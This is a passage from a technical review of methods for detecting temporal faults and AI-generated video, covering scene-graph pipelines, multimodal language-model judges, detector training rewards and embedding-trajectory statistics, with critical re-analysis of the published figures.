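For faults over time, the full version of SoraDetector has a precision of 46.91% and a recall of 45.48%. The 50 clips contain about 97 such faults, so it found roughly 44 of them and raised about 50 false reports. The scoring is described only in terms of the type of fault, not its time or place, so a tool that has to locate the fault would probably score lower. But annotators were told to prioritize the most prominent type when a clip had several, so some of the "false" reports may be real faults that nobody labelled.

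### The 98% figure

Chu and colleagues call the last two columns precision and cite the 98% as evidence that the method works. The 98% can't be precision on these clips, because with 46 faulty clips the highest precision short of 100% is 46 correct alarms out of 47, or 97.87%. All 16 yes/no figures in the paper's table are multiples of 2%, as accuracy over 50 clips would be.

If the 98% figure is accuracy, SoraDetector classified 49 of the 50 clips correctly. Labeling every clip faulty would be correct for 46, or 92%. SoraDetector must have passed at least three of the four clean clips, which is encouraging, but four clips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if it passed all four, the true rate could be as high as 60%.

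The 64% is more relevant to temporal inconsistency: SoraDetector correctly judged whether a clip had any fault over time in 32 of the 50 clips. The dataset's description doesn't give the number of clips with such a fault, but the clips average almost two of these faults each, so it is probably more than 32. If so, flagging every clip would have been more accurate.

No independent group seems to have repeated the test, although Chu and colleagues released their code and data.

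### Did the graph make the difference?

When Chu and colleagues removed the dynamic graph, they also removed the step in which GPT-4 writes down how each object changes. The gain could therefore come from having GPT-4 describe the changes before judging them, whether or not the description is a graph.

The table supports that explanation. The version without single-frame graphs had no triples but still described the changes, and its F1 for faults over time fell by only 0.38. The triples did help with single-frame faults, where the F1 more than halved without them. A fair test of the dynamic graph would replace it with a prose description of the same changes, but Chu and colleagues didn't run one.

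Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different task in June 2026. Their reward model, SG-PVR, scores generated videos so that developers can train a generator or pick the best of several clips. It extracts a graph from the video and splits the prompt into small claims, such as "the cat is black". It checks each claim against both the graph and the video, and scores how well the video matches the prompt from 1 to 5.

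One test of SG-PVR uses 600 pairs of videos that differ only in timing, such as the order of events. Each pair comes with two prompts, and the model has to prefer the right video for both. SG-PVR succeeded on 31.4% of the pairs, compared with 30.5% for a version without the graph and 26.2% for a version that used a prose caption instead. Three training runs of the full model had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the graph's lead over no graph may be noise. Its lead over the caption is more convincing, and suggests that a graph is a better format than prose for a model that needs written notes. None of the three versions is good at the task, since random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs.

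The graph helped much more on another benchmark, where the task is to judge whether a video matches its prompt. For prompts about a change of state, accuracy was 71.2% with the graph and 53.8% without it.

When Kim and colleagues also deleted or replaced up to three quarters of the graph's entries, accuracy on a third benchmark fell by at most 3.6 points, and most of that drop came from changing the first quarter. Deleting the entries relevant to a claim changed only about 11% of the judgments. The model apparently relies on the video when the graph is poor, which protects it from extraction errors but also limits how much a good graph can help.

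*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from questions instead of objects. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions such as "Are there two pillows?" and "Do the pillows visibly deform or compress upon impact?" The edges record which questions depend on others. If there are no pillows, the program answers "no" to all questions about their deformation without asking them. On 195 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 without the dependencies.

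The bigger limit is the model that answers the questions, which agreed with people on only 64.6% of the physics questions. When people answered instead, the correlation rose to 0.80, though Pothiraj and colleagues collected human answers for only 30 clips. The method also can't detect faults in things the prompt doesn't mention or imply, such as a lamp that vanishes in the background.

The third comparison uses recorded video. In *Synthetic Visual Genome 2*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TRASER, a model that turns a video and its object tracks into a graph. They then had GPT-4.1 answer questions about videos with and without TRASER's graphs.

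| Test | With the graph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: F1 for faults over time (dynamic graph removed) | 46.2 | 6.0 |
| Kim and colleagues: pairs that differ only in timing | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: prompts about a change of state | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: prompts about interactions | 46.3% | 31.6% |
| Pothiraj and colleagues: correlation with human ratings (dependencies removed) | 0.48 | 0.44 |
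| Gao and colleagues: 1,000 open questions | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Gao and colleagues: 500 multiple-choice questions | 71.4% | 66.8% |

The later gains range from almost nothing to 17 points, well below the 40 points in the first row. One likely reason is that newer models process video better, so they gain less from an intermediate step. A bad graph can also lower accuracy. When Gao and colleagues used graphs from a weaker extractor, accuracy on the open questions fell from 25.9% to 24.8%.

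None of the later tests measures how well a tool lists the faults in a clip, which is what SoraDetector is meant to do. It is still unknown whether a graph helps a current model do this. To find out, a tester could give the same model the same frames alone, with a prose description of the changes, and with a graph. The test set should include at least 100 clean clips. If a tool wrongly flags five of 100, its false-alarm rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which is a usable estimate.

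### RGraph-Eval: comparing two graphs

RGraph-Eval, which Lazarev and colleagues released in October 2026, instead scores how well a graph built from a generated robot video matches one built from a recorded demonstration of the same task.

After the tracking and relation steps described earlier, a depth model estimates the handled object's path in three dimensions. The program samples up to 30 moments from each video and computes three scores between 0 and 1.

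The first, $O$, measures whether the same objects are visible:

$$O = \frac{2\sum_i |B_i^p \cap B_i^r|}{\sum_i \left(|B_i^p| + |B_i^r|\right)}$$

Here $B_i^p$ and $B_i^r$ are the sets of objects visible at moment $i$ in the generated and the recorded video, not counting the robot.

The second, $R$, measures whether the same relations begin and end in the same order. It calculates

$$\frac{2\,\text{LCS}(E^p, E^r)}{|E^p| + |E^r|}$$

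for states such as "on" or "holding" and again for actions such as "grasping", and averages the two results. $E^p$ and $E^r$ are the lists of changes in each video, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of changes that appears in both in the same order. Suppose a robot should move a bowl from a table to a napkin. In the recording, the bowl leaves the table, the robot holds it, the robot lets go, and the bowl is on the napkin. If the generated bowl ends up back on the table, three of the four changes match and the result for states is 6/8, or 0.75.

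The third, $T$, compares the shape of the object's path:

$$T = \frac{m}{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|D_{ij}^p - D_{ij}^r|}{m^2 s}\right)$$

$D_{ij}$ is the distance between the object's positions at moments $i$ and $j$, scaled by its depth. $s$ is the object's greatest distance from its starting point in the recording, and $m/N$ is the share of moments at which the program can locate it in both videos. Because $T$ uses only distances between positions, the two reconstructions don't have to share a coordinate system. The final score is the average of $O$, $R$ and $T$.

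This average is a poor fault detector. Suppose the generated bowl reaches the napkin correctly and then vanishes for the last 6 of 30 moments, while the table and napkin stay in view. $O$ is 168/174, or 0.97. $T$ is 24/30, or 0.80, if the path is otherwise identical. If the relation changes still match, $R$ is 1 and the total is 0.92. The best of the three generators that Lazarev and colleagues tested averaged 0.912, so this faulty clip would score above that generator's average. The sets behind $O$ differ at moment 25, as soon as the bowl vanishes, so a fault detector should use those sets instead of the average.

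Lazarev and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the score and human ratings, but they calculated it from only three points, the average score and average rating for each of three generators. One person rated 30 clips from each generator. If the score were unrelated to the ratings, a correlation at least that high would still arise by chance about one time in thirteen. Three points are also too few to judge the score's components. Without the relation changes, the correlation with the overall rating rises slightly, from 0.972 to 0.981, though $O$ and $T$ reach only 0.57 and 0.51 alone. For a single clip, a more realistic expectation is the correlation of 0.48 that Pothiraj and colleagues found over 195 clips.

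The evidence for the graphs themselves is better. On videos that people checked, the relations had an F1 of 82.66%. Lazarev and colleagues estimated an F1 of 72.31% for their whole set of 1,000 scenes, using an AI judge's labels corrected with the human labels. Both figures are for recorded robot videos and cover only four groups of relations, such as "on" and "inside". They don't show how well the program identifies relations in generated videos, such as one in which a gripper melts into a cup.

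### How extraction errors become false faults

Errors of this size matter more for fault detection than for describing a video, because a rule that looks for changes compares two readings, and either one can be wrong. Gao and colleagues built graphs for 636,000 videos automatically, and people judged 85.4% of a sample of about 1,100 relations to be correct. If a program read each frame with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would read a relation correctly in two frames only 73% of the time:

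$$0.854^2 = 0.729$$

The program would misread an unchanged relation in exactly one of the two frames about 25% of the time, so the relation would seem to change. If it compares 100 relations between two frames and two of them really do change implausibly, the other 98 would produce about 24 false changes. Even if the program catches both real changes, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Over ten keyframes, it would read an unchanged relation correctly every time in only 21% of cases.

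The real rate of false changes could be higher or lower than 25%, because the 85.4% is for relations that each carry a time span, not for readings of single frames. Errors in neighbouring frames are also unlikely to be independent. Gao and colleagues attribute 86% of the relation errors to wrong relation words in crowded scenes or behind occluders, and the same crowd or occluder is usually still there in the next frame. If errors in the two frames had a correlation of 0.5, false changes would fall from 25% to about 12%, but they would still outnumber the real ones by about six to one in the example.

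Accuracy also doesn't measure what the graph leaves out. Gao and colleagues gave TRASER and GPT-5 the correct object tracks and asked for the relations. Each model recovered only 16% to 23% of the complete triples with roughly the right time span, depending on the dataset. Lazarev and colleagues adapted the pipeline that Gao and colleagues had used for their dataset and ran it on robot videos. Of the relations it reported, 75% were correct, but it found only 19% of those present. Such omissions make relations seem to end for no reason.

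Using the previous frame's graph as context reduces this flicker, but it also makes each graph depend on the one before. *SceneGraphVLM* measures the effect on a small model that takes about one second per graph. The model's score, the average of its F1 for objects and its F1 for relations, was 0.688 when it received the correct graph for the previous frame and 0.365 when it received its own previous graph, as it would in real use. In the second case, its F1 for relations alone was only 0.227. Some of the higher score may come from copying, since adjacent frames usually have nearly the same graph. A model that copies the last graph would fail as a fault detector, because it wouldn't record the cup's disappearance.

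### What later designs do about the errors

The simplest remedy, which needs no new model, is to report a change only when the program detects the old relation in two consecutive frames and the new one in the next two. With independent errors at the rate above, this reduces false changes from 25% to about 3%. The rule misses changes that last for a single sampled frame, and it helps less when the same obstacle causes the same error in several consecutive frames.

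Persistent masks address identity errors. SoraDetector could confuse two basketballs because it identified them only by name, while Lazarev et al. and Gao et al. attach each relation to tracked objects. Tracking lets a program average evidence over many frames, but it doesn't correct a wrong relation between two correctly tracked objects.

Lazarev and colleagues use a second pass over the frames and masks to check which object the robot touched, when it lifted the object and where the object ended up. This pass can remove facts that the video doesn't support. Gao and colleagues use SAM 3 in a similar way to discard objects whose labels it can't confirm. Checks that only remove things should raise precision and can't raise recall, which is consistent with the 94% precision and 74% recall that RGraph-Eval achieved for relations. Neither paper's ablations test the checking step separately, so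 its benefit is unknown. In a fault detector, the checking step should mark doubtful relations as uncertain instead of deleting them, because a deletion would look like a change in the video.

A reference video also helps because a mistake the extractor makes in both videos mostly cancels out. *LoopNav* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference video to test models that generate walks through the video game Minecraft. The player walks from A to B and back, and the model has to generate the return trip. SAM 3 marks the buildings, trees and other objects in the generated and the real return, and the program pairs objects of the same kind whose centres are close together. The score is high if most objects have a partner.

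Lian and colleagues tested the score by altering real videos. It stayed stable when they shifted, rotated or rescaled the picture slightly, and dropped sharply when they deleted objects or swapped their positions. It also stayed stable when they changed the colours, which is a drawback for finding changes of identity, so they added separate measures of shape and texture. Although they call it a scene graph score, it compares only the types and positions of objects, not relations such as "inside" or "holding".

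A reference video has to show the same events as the generated clip, and most people who check a clip don't have one. Lazarev and colleagues acknowledge that even with a reference, a robot that does the task correctly in a different way may get a lower score.

*HALLELUAI* (July 2026) checks clips made from a still image, using that image as its reference. A multimodal language model lists the objects in the image, then receives the list, the image and sampled frames, and rates each type of fault from 0 to 10. This resembles SoraDetector without the graph. A separate check compares each frame with the image to determine whether a new object entered naturally, came into view as the camera moved, or appeared abruptly. One positive frame is enough to flag the video, so if the model wrongly flags 2% of frames, independently, it will flag 28% of clean videos with 16 sampled frames.

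Some graph-based detectors build their graphs from image patches rather than objects. *When Deepfake Detection Meets Graph Neural Network* (2025) divides each frame into patches and makes each patch a node. Edges connect neighbouring patches within a frame and corresponding patches across frames, and a neural network learns from the whole graph whether the video was generated. Such a detector can use inconsistencies over time as evidence, but it can't report that a cup disappeared, because its nodes don't represent objects.

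## Asking a multimodal language model to find the fault

The simplest alternative to a graph is to give a multimodal language model some frames from the clip and ask what changed. In 2024, SoraDetector without its graphs did this with GPT-4 and found almost none of the temporal faults. Models have improved much since then, and anyone can now run this check in a minute without a tracker. How reliable the answer is depends on the frames, the question and the model.

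### Choosing the frames and the question

A model can miss a short fault if it sees only some of a video's frames. A fault that lasts two frames of an 81-frame, five-second clip has a 17.5% chance of appearing in a sample of eight evenly spaced frames. The chance rises to 37.5% with 16 frames and 50% with four frames a second. Zou and colleagues gave eight frames to each model they tested on GenVideoLens, and Skyra receives 16. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for physics in generated video, uses four a second.

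Sending the model every frame doesn't reliably help. When Zou and colleagues did so, the F1 score for detecting inconsistency between frames fell from 0.27 to 0.07 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B but rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for InternVL3.5-8B. Two passes would probably work better, with the first covering the whole clip at a few frames a second and the second sending every frame around a suspicious moment.

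Each frame should have a timestamp in seconds. Skyra's prompt puts one before every frame, so the model can place a fault between 2.34 and 3.41 seconds instead of "near the middle". The prompt also requires a fault type and a bounding box for each finding. A person can check "the cup disappears between 3.3 and 3.6 seconds, lower left" in a few seconds, but would have to watch the whole clip to check "a cup disappears".

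Asking one question at a time is safer. Zou and colleagues put 5, 10 or 15 questions about a clip into one prompt, and their two test models gave the same answer to all of them for more than 90% of clips. A checklist can also push a model towards finding fault. When asked directly whether clips were real or generated, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 58% of the time. After working through 15 questions it was right 80% of the time, but only because it called every clip generated, and 400 of the 500 were.

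### Ratings and yes/no questions

Many benchmarks have the model rate videos from 1 to 5. *Video-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to give every video the same middling score when it rated them one at a time, so the benchmark shows it several videos made from the same prompt for comparison. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.639 to 0.733 for image quality, but it only rose from 0.526 to 0.531 for temporal consistency. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.402 for temporal consistency, without explaining the difference.

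Even people agree only moderately on such ratings. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, human raters reached 0.57 with each other on temporal consistency and 0.48 with the model. The model's ratings also vary between identical runs. In three runs on image quality, it gave 67% of the videos the same rating each time. A newer model can also be a worse judge. From one release of GPT-4o to the next, the correlation with human ratings of motion fell from 0.469 to 0.309. Anyone who compares generators this way should keep the judge's version fixed and repeat each rating.

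Cui, Zeng and colleagues use Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate object persistence from 1 to 5. A 5 means full consistency, a 4 minor flicker, a 3 noticeable problems, a 2 major inconsistencies, and a 1 severe disappearance or changes of identity. The scale is reasonable for comparing generators, but the model returns only a number, without the time of the fault or a reason for the score. It is also unclear how to score a cup that vanishes for two frames and then returns.

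Their yes/no prompt suits fault detection better. GPT-6.1 Sol receives a list of conditions, such as whether a ball speeds up as it falls, and marks each one as met or violated. Each judgment must cite at least one frame and something visible in it. The model may not use the generation prompt or common-sense predictions as evidence, which is especially useful here because common sense doesn't predict faults. Someone checking the wolf pups could use the same format with the condition "the number of pups stays the same in every frame".

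Some conditions should describe a fault and others its absence, because models can lean towards one answer. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini correctly said "no" 30 percentage points less often than Qwen2.5-72B because it reported events that weren't in the frames. The prompt's wording can also change the result. In *Order Matters* (2026), which tests judgments about image sequences, one judge model's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.46 across five prompts.

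### Swapped frames

A model that receives frames in order doesn't necessarily use the order. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) built TimeCatch to test this. They took sequences of four to eight frames, swapped two neighbouring frames in some of them, and asked models whether a swap had occurred. As a control, they replaced one frame with random noise and asked whether any frame was corrupted. In both tests, guessing is right half the time.

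Qwen3-VL-8B did best overall of the five open models that Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tested. The last two columns show a smaller model's results before and after they trained it to detect swaps in CLEVRER, one of the four datasets.

| Sequences | Noise frame, Qwen3-VL-8B | Swap, Qwen3-VL-8B | Swap, Qwen3-VL-2B | Swap, Qwen3-VL-2B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding 3D objects (CLEVRER) | 93.3% | 51.9% | 49.6% | 96.5% |
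| Colliding 2D shapes (CRAFT) | 98.1% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 99.6% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Competitive diving (MTL-AQA) | 94.1% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 68.1% |

Noise is much easier to see than a swap, so the gap between the first two columns exaggerates how much trouble the models have with time. Comparing the models with people is fairer. On a subset of the same sequences, people correctly detected 75.0% to 91.7% of swaps, depending on the dataset, and no model exceeded 70% on any dataset.

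Four other prompt wordings, including one that told the model to check every pair of neighbouring frames, barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy. Letting it reason first helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Removing the text that described each scene raised accuracy by 17.2 points on the diving sequences and 7.0 on CLEVRER, but lowered it by a point on driving. A description such as "a forward dive with 2.5 somersaults" may bias the model's answer towards what should happen. For fault detection, this is a reason to leave the generation prompt out of the first pass and use it afterwards to avoid flagging changes that the user requested.

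The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL detected swaps better than the smaller versions but still had trouble. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas didn't test any proprietary models, so their result may not hold for GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4. Swaps also differ from most faults. A model that ignores frame order could still notice five pups in one frame and six in another, but it couldn't tell whether a pup had appeared or vanished.

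### What GenVideoLens found

Zou and colleagues also tested whether models use frame order, by shuffling or repeating the frames of generated clips. Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 for detecting inconsistency between frames was 0.27 in the right order, 0.26 after shuffling and 0.27 with repeated frames. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.07 in all three cases. Even when given optical flow and a map of the differences between frames, the two models were only 51% and 49% accurate on clips with physical interactions.

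The shuffling test covered only those two models, but the main comparison included eleven. These are some of the F1 scores for finding faults, with one question per prompt. BusterX++ is an open model trained to detect generated media.

| Model | Consistency between frames | Movement of faces and bodies | Temporal logic | Physical interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
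| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| BusterX++ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that models are weak on temporal cues. The last three columns support this, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher on consistency between frames than on any of the other 14 categories. A score of 0.68 is still hard to interpret, because the scores come only from generated clips and F1 depends on how many of them have the fault. If half did, a program that flagged every clip would score 0.67. Showing that a model can detect these faults would also require measuring how often it flags clips that don't have them.

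### What training adds

The last column of the swap table suggests that at least some of the weakness comes from training data. After training on CLEVRER, a model a quarter the size of Qwen3-VL-8B detected swaps in that dataset almost perfectly. But it gained only 13 points on the 2D shapes and almost nothing on driving. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to CLEVRER.

Li and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale with Skyra. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because existing models, even with careful prompts, were often less than 60% accurate at telling generated video from real. Some missed subtle faults, and others mistook motion blur and compression for faults.

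In the first of Skyra's two training stages, the model learned to imitate written inspections of videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the inspections. For generated videos, it expanded the human fault labels into step-by-step reasoning that gave the type, time span and box for each fault. For each matched real clip, it wrote a similar inspection of the same regions and reported no faults.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

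$$R = 0.8\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{chk}}, \qquad r_{\text{chk}} = \min\big(\ln(1+N),\ \ln 4\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for calling a generated video real and -0.2 for calling a real video generated. $N$ is the number of regions that the model inspects in the required format, and regions beyond the third add no reward. Li and colleagues added the -0.2 penalty because the model drifted towards calling everything generated when both errors scored the same.

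The formula doesn't account for whether the inspected regions contain a fault. A correct verdict with three inspected regions gets a reward of about 1.08 whether the faults are real or invented. Training on this reward can therefore improve the verdicts without making the explanations more accurate.

The table gives Skyra's provenance detection accuracy on three tests: new clips from generators it had trained on, clips from other generators, and an older public dataset called GenVideo.

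| Version | Known generators | New generators | GenVideo | Recall on GenVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step reasoning | 57.27% | 53.99% | 51.89% | 6.78% |
| No supervised stage | 70.91% | 75.87% | 68.34% | 34.50% |
| Supervised stage only | 92.62% | 88.95% | 63.98% | 28.70% |
| Both stages | 93.58% | 89.84% | 71.78% | 45.60% |

The written reasoning made the largest difference. The supervised stage helped greatly on the first two tests but lowered accuracy on GenVideo, which Li and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting. Reinforcement learning more than recovered that loss, but the final model still missed over half of GenVideo's generated clips. The 89.84% on new generators is more encouraging, although those clips had the same length and resolution as the training clips, and most came with matched real videos. Checking a clip from an unknown source is more like the GenVideo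 test.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VidGuard-R1*, tried to reward attention to time directly. They also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on pairs of real and generated videos that shared a first frame. For each training video, they made an altered copy in which a segment repeated or ran backwards. The model earned a bonus for calling the copy fake, 0.5 if the original was real and 0.3 if it was generated. It got the bonus only if it also classified the original correctly and more than 80% of its answers about altered copies were correct.

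The temporal reward raised accuracy from 81.30% to 82.17% on clips from CogVideoX and from 81.90% to 83.72% on clips from HunyuanVideo. A different reward, for estimating how many denoising steps had produced a clip, gave 84.32% and 86.17%. The temporal reward helped a little, but cues about picture quality seem to have helped more.

The bonus also teaches the model to call a recorded clip with a reversed segment fake, which confuses editing with generation. A reversed segment is unlike the faults in generated video, such as a cup that vanishes or a face that drifts. Training would be closer to fault detection if it planted those faults in clean clips and rewarded the model for naming the right type, time and place.

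### Good explanations for wrong verdicts

Li and colleagues published several answers from models that had no special training, and two of them are worth reading closely.

The first is about a real video of a woman preparing food in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified chopped ingredients in her bowl at 4.62 seconds and classified the bowl as empty at 5.00 seconds, while she was still tilting it towards a blender. It labelled this an abnormal disappearance, gave a time span and a box, added a second fault because she was pouring from an empty bowl, and concluded that the video was fake. The explanation is specific and plausible, but the conclusion is wrong. The ingredients may have slid out of view as the bowl tipped, or already fallen out. Checking the roughly six frames between the two it compared would probably show what happened.

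The second example is about a generated video of two men at an outdoor event, in which an annotator had found an abnormal human body. GPT-4.1 mini described the scene at length, attributed the blur on one man's arm and face to fast movement, and answered that the video was real. It described the man in white as standing close to the other man at 3.62 seconds and gone at 4.00 seconds. He may have stepped out of the frame, but the model reported no abnormal disappearances and did not mention how he left.

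A model can also give bad reasons for a correct verdict. BusterX++ correctly called a generated workshop scene fake, but cited even lighting, a tidy set and a presenter with practised gestures, all of which are common in professional recordings. Skyra correctly flagged a clip of tea pouring into a mug, but its explanation, that the ripples seemed to cancel each other out in mid-air, makes little sense for ripples in a mug.

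Human ratings of explanations don't necessarily catch invented faults. Five annotators read VidGuard-R1's explanations for 20 generated clips that it had classified correctly. They judged that 89% of the explanations matched the verdict and rated their quality 3.9 out of 5 on average. But an explanation can match its verdict even if the fault it describes isn't in the clip, and the study left out clips the model misclassified. Park and colleagues themselves warn that the explanations can contain hallucinations.

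The model's explanation is therefore most useful as a list of places to look. If it reports a disappearance, a program can run a detector on every frame in the time span. If it reports a change of colour, the program can compare crops from before and after the change. If the check doesn't confirm the reported fault, the program should discard it, however well the model described it.

### Can a language model replace human judges?

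Researchers disagree about whether to use these models to score video generators. Zhang and colleagues, who built WROP, used human judges because they consider language models unreliable at judging object permanence. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer Memobench's questions and found that its answers matched the human majority's 92.9% of the time.

The two positions are compatible because the judges face different tasks. A WROP judge has to notice an extra ball or the wrong cup without being prompted. Memobench's judge answers one specific question at a time, from a list that Chen and colleagues had already filtered. The 92.9% also comes from reference videos, in which nothing goes wrong.

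Other benchmarks give Zhang and colleagues some support. The five models in *WorldBench* (2026) did worst on scenes about object permanence and best on scenes about motion. *MBench* (2026) asked a model an easier question, whether a generated clip put the subject through the intended memory test, and compared its answers with 400 human labels. The model was 86% accurate for objects, where it missed none of the valid tests, but only 70% accurate for people. Even confirming that someone left the picture therefore needs some human checking.

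*PhysQ2QBench* provides the strongest evidence for newer judges. Across its yes/no conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the same score as the reference on 95.3% of videos, and tied with the more expensive GPT-6 Astra for the lowest average error. The conditions are about direction, trend, order and stability, so this is an advance on models that can't detect a swapped pair of frames. But some of the reference answers come from a physics simulator, in which balls fall as they should, so a judge could often be right about those clips by guessing from common sense, which the prompt forbids. As with Memobench, the high score may not carry over to clips that contain a fault.

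In the RoboProbe test in late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon raised false alarms on only 0.8% of real recordings. That rate is far lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistake with the bowl would suggest, although robot recordings usually have a fixed camera and few objects.

Testing a current model on the same WROP clips that people judged, with each fault labeled, would make the dispute easier to settle. Until then, a team that wants to use a model as a judge can run its own small test. It needs about 50 clips with a known fault and 50 clean ones, all from the generator and the kind of scene it cares about. If the judge catches 40 of the 50 faults, its recall is probably between 67% and 89%. Its answers on the clean clips show how many false reports to expect.

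## Deciding from temporal evidence whether a video is AI-generated

A fault that survives the checks for occlusion, cuts, blur, compression and editing is strong evidence that a generator made at least part of the clip, because a real runner, for example, doesn't vanish between frames. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence that a camera recorded the clip. Suppose careful checking confirms a fault in 60% of generated clips and, mistakenly, in 1% of recorded ones. If the clip is equally likely to be either, a confirmed fault raises the probability that it is generated from 50% to 98%, but finding no fault lowers it only to 29%. If generators improve until 20% of their clips contain a fault, a confirmed fault still raises the probability to 95%, while finding none lowers it to 45%.

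The 1% depends on what counts as a recorded clip. *EA-Swin* (Mai, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) included video-game footage among its real videos because bugs in games also produce impossible events. A fault also can't show whether a generator made the whole clip or only changed one region of a recording.

Many generated clips have no visible fault, so detectors also use statistics that a viewer wouldn't notice. Many detectors sample a second or two of video and use a pretrained network to turn each frame into an embedding. The embeddings form a path with one point per frame, and each step is the change from one frame to the next.

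### The length and direction of each step

Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, used only the lengths of the steps. Their detector, D3, takes up to two seconds of video at eight frames per second. If $F_0(k)$ is the embedding of frame $k$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames, it computes

$$F_1(k) = \frac{\lVert F_0(k+1) - F_0(k)\rVert}{\Delta t}, \qquad F_2(k) = \frac{F_1(k) - F_1(k-1)}{\Delta t}$$

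$F_1$ is like speed and $F_2$ like acceleration. The score is the standard deviation of $F_2$, and a low score suggests that the clip is generated. For example, if five steps in a recorded clip have lengths of 0.20, 0.35, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.22, and $\Delta t$ is 1, the standard deviation of the changes from one step to the next is 0.17. For a generated clip with lengths of 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.22, it is 0.017. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the many influences that disturb motion in real scenes and that generators smooth out.

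D3 needs no training. On GenVideo, a dataset of videos from older generators, its average precision was 98.5%, compared with 88.1% for the best competing method. But it ignores direction, so a path that turns sharply but has steps of equal length scores zero, the same as a perfectly smooth one.

ReStraV, from Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, measures turns as well as lengths. It relies on a hypothesis from neuroscience that the visual system represents natural video as a fairly straight path. According to *RADAR* (2026), recorded videos follow straighter paths than generated ones in the network's embeddings too. The angle between two successive steps $\Delta Z_{t-1}$ and $\Delta Z_t$, as *Detecting AI-Generated Videos with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) defines it, is

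$$\theta_t = \arccos \frac{\Delta Z_t \cdot \Delta Z_{t-1}}{\lVert \Delta Z_t\rVert\,\lVert \Delta Z_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The angle between successive steps is 0 degrees if the path continues straight ahead. If every frame flickers independently around an unchanging picture, the angle is about 120 degrees, because each step tends to undo part of the last one. Flicker should raise the curvature most in a nearly static scene. Sensor noise should have the same effect in a recording from a tripod, if it affects the embeddings.

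*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) describes the procedure, which takes 24 frames from the middle two seconds of a video, embeds them with DINOv2, and summarizes the lengths and angles in 21 numbers. A small classifier, trained on recorded and generated clips, uses these numbers to decide whether the video is AI-generated. Internò and colleagues reported 97.2% accuracy on VidProM, a set of clips from older generators.

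Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, kept only the direction of each step. Their detector, STALL, learns from recorded videos which directions are common. It divides a new step $\Delta_t$ by its length, subtracts the average real step $\mu$, and multiplies by a matrix $W$ that equalizes the spread of real steps in every direction. The log-likelihood of the result is

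$$z_t = W\left(\frac{\Delta_t}{\lVert\Delta_t\rVert} - \mu\right), \qquad \ell(z_t) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(d\log 2\pi + \lVert z_t\rVert^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and real steps varied around zero with a variance of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A step entirely along the first has $\lVert z\rVert^2 = 1.25$, and a step entirely along the second has 5, which makes it about 6.5 times less likely.

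The clip's temporal score is the likelihood of its least likely step, so one strange moment can lower it. STALL also scores how typical the individual frames are. It ranks both scores against recorded clips and averages the ranks. A clip whose temporal score beats 10% of recorded clips and whose frame score beats 40% gets 0.25. The change between identical neighbouring frames is zero and has no direction, so STALL skips those steps and can't use a freeze as evidence.

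### Comparing every pair of frames

A video can change by ordinary amounts from one frame to the next and still not progress. In a recorded walk through a market, new stalls and people keep coming into view, but a generated version may show the same woman in front of the same stall for five seconds. *ATSS* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by comparing every frame with every other.

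ATSS first has a model write a caption for each frame, then embeds both the frames ($v$) and the captions ($e$). It builds three tables of cosine similarities:

$$S^{(v)}_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad S^{(t)}_{ij} = \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad S^{(c)}_{ij} = \cos(v_i, e_j)$$

The first table compares frames with frames, the second captions with captions, and the third frames with captions. With 16 frames, each of the first two tables has 120 distinct pairs, only 15 of which are neighbours. A trained network then classifies the tables. Wang and colleagues expect generated clips to have high, uniform values because the prompt or first frame ties the whole clip to one description. A real interview shot with a fixed camera should also produce high values, so the training data needs plenty of such clips.

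### Change that motion doesn't explain

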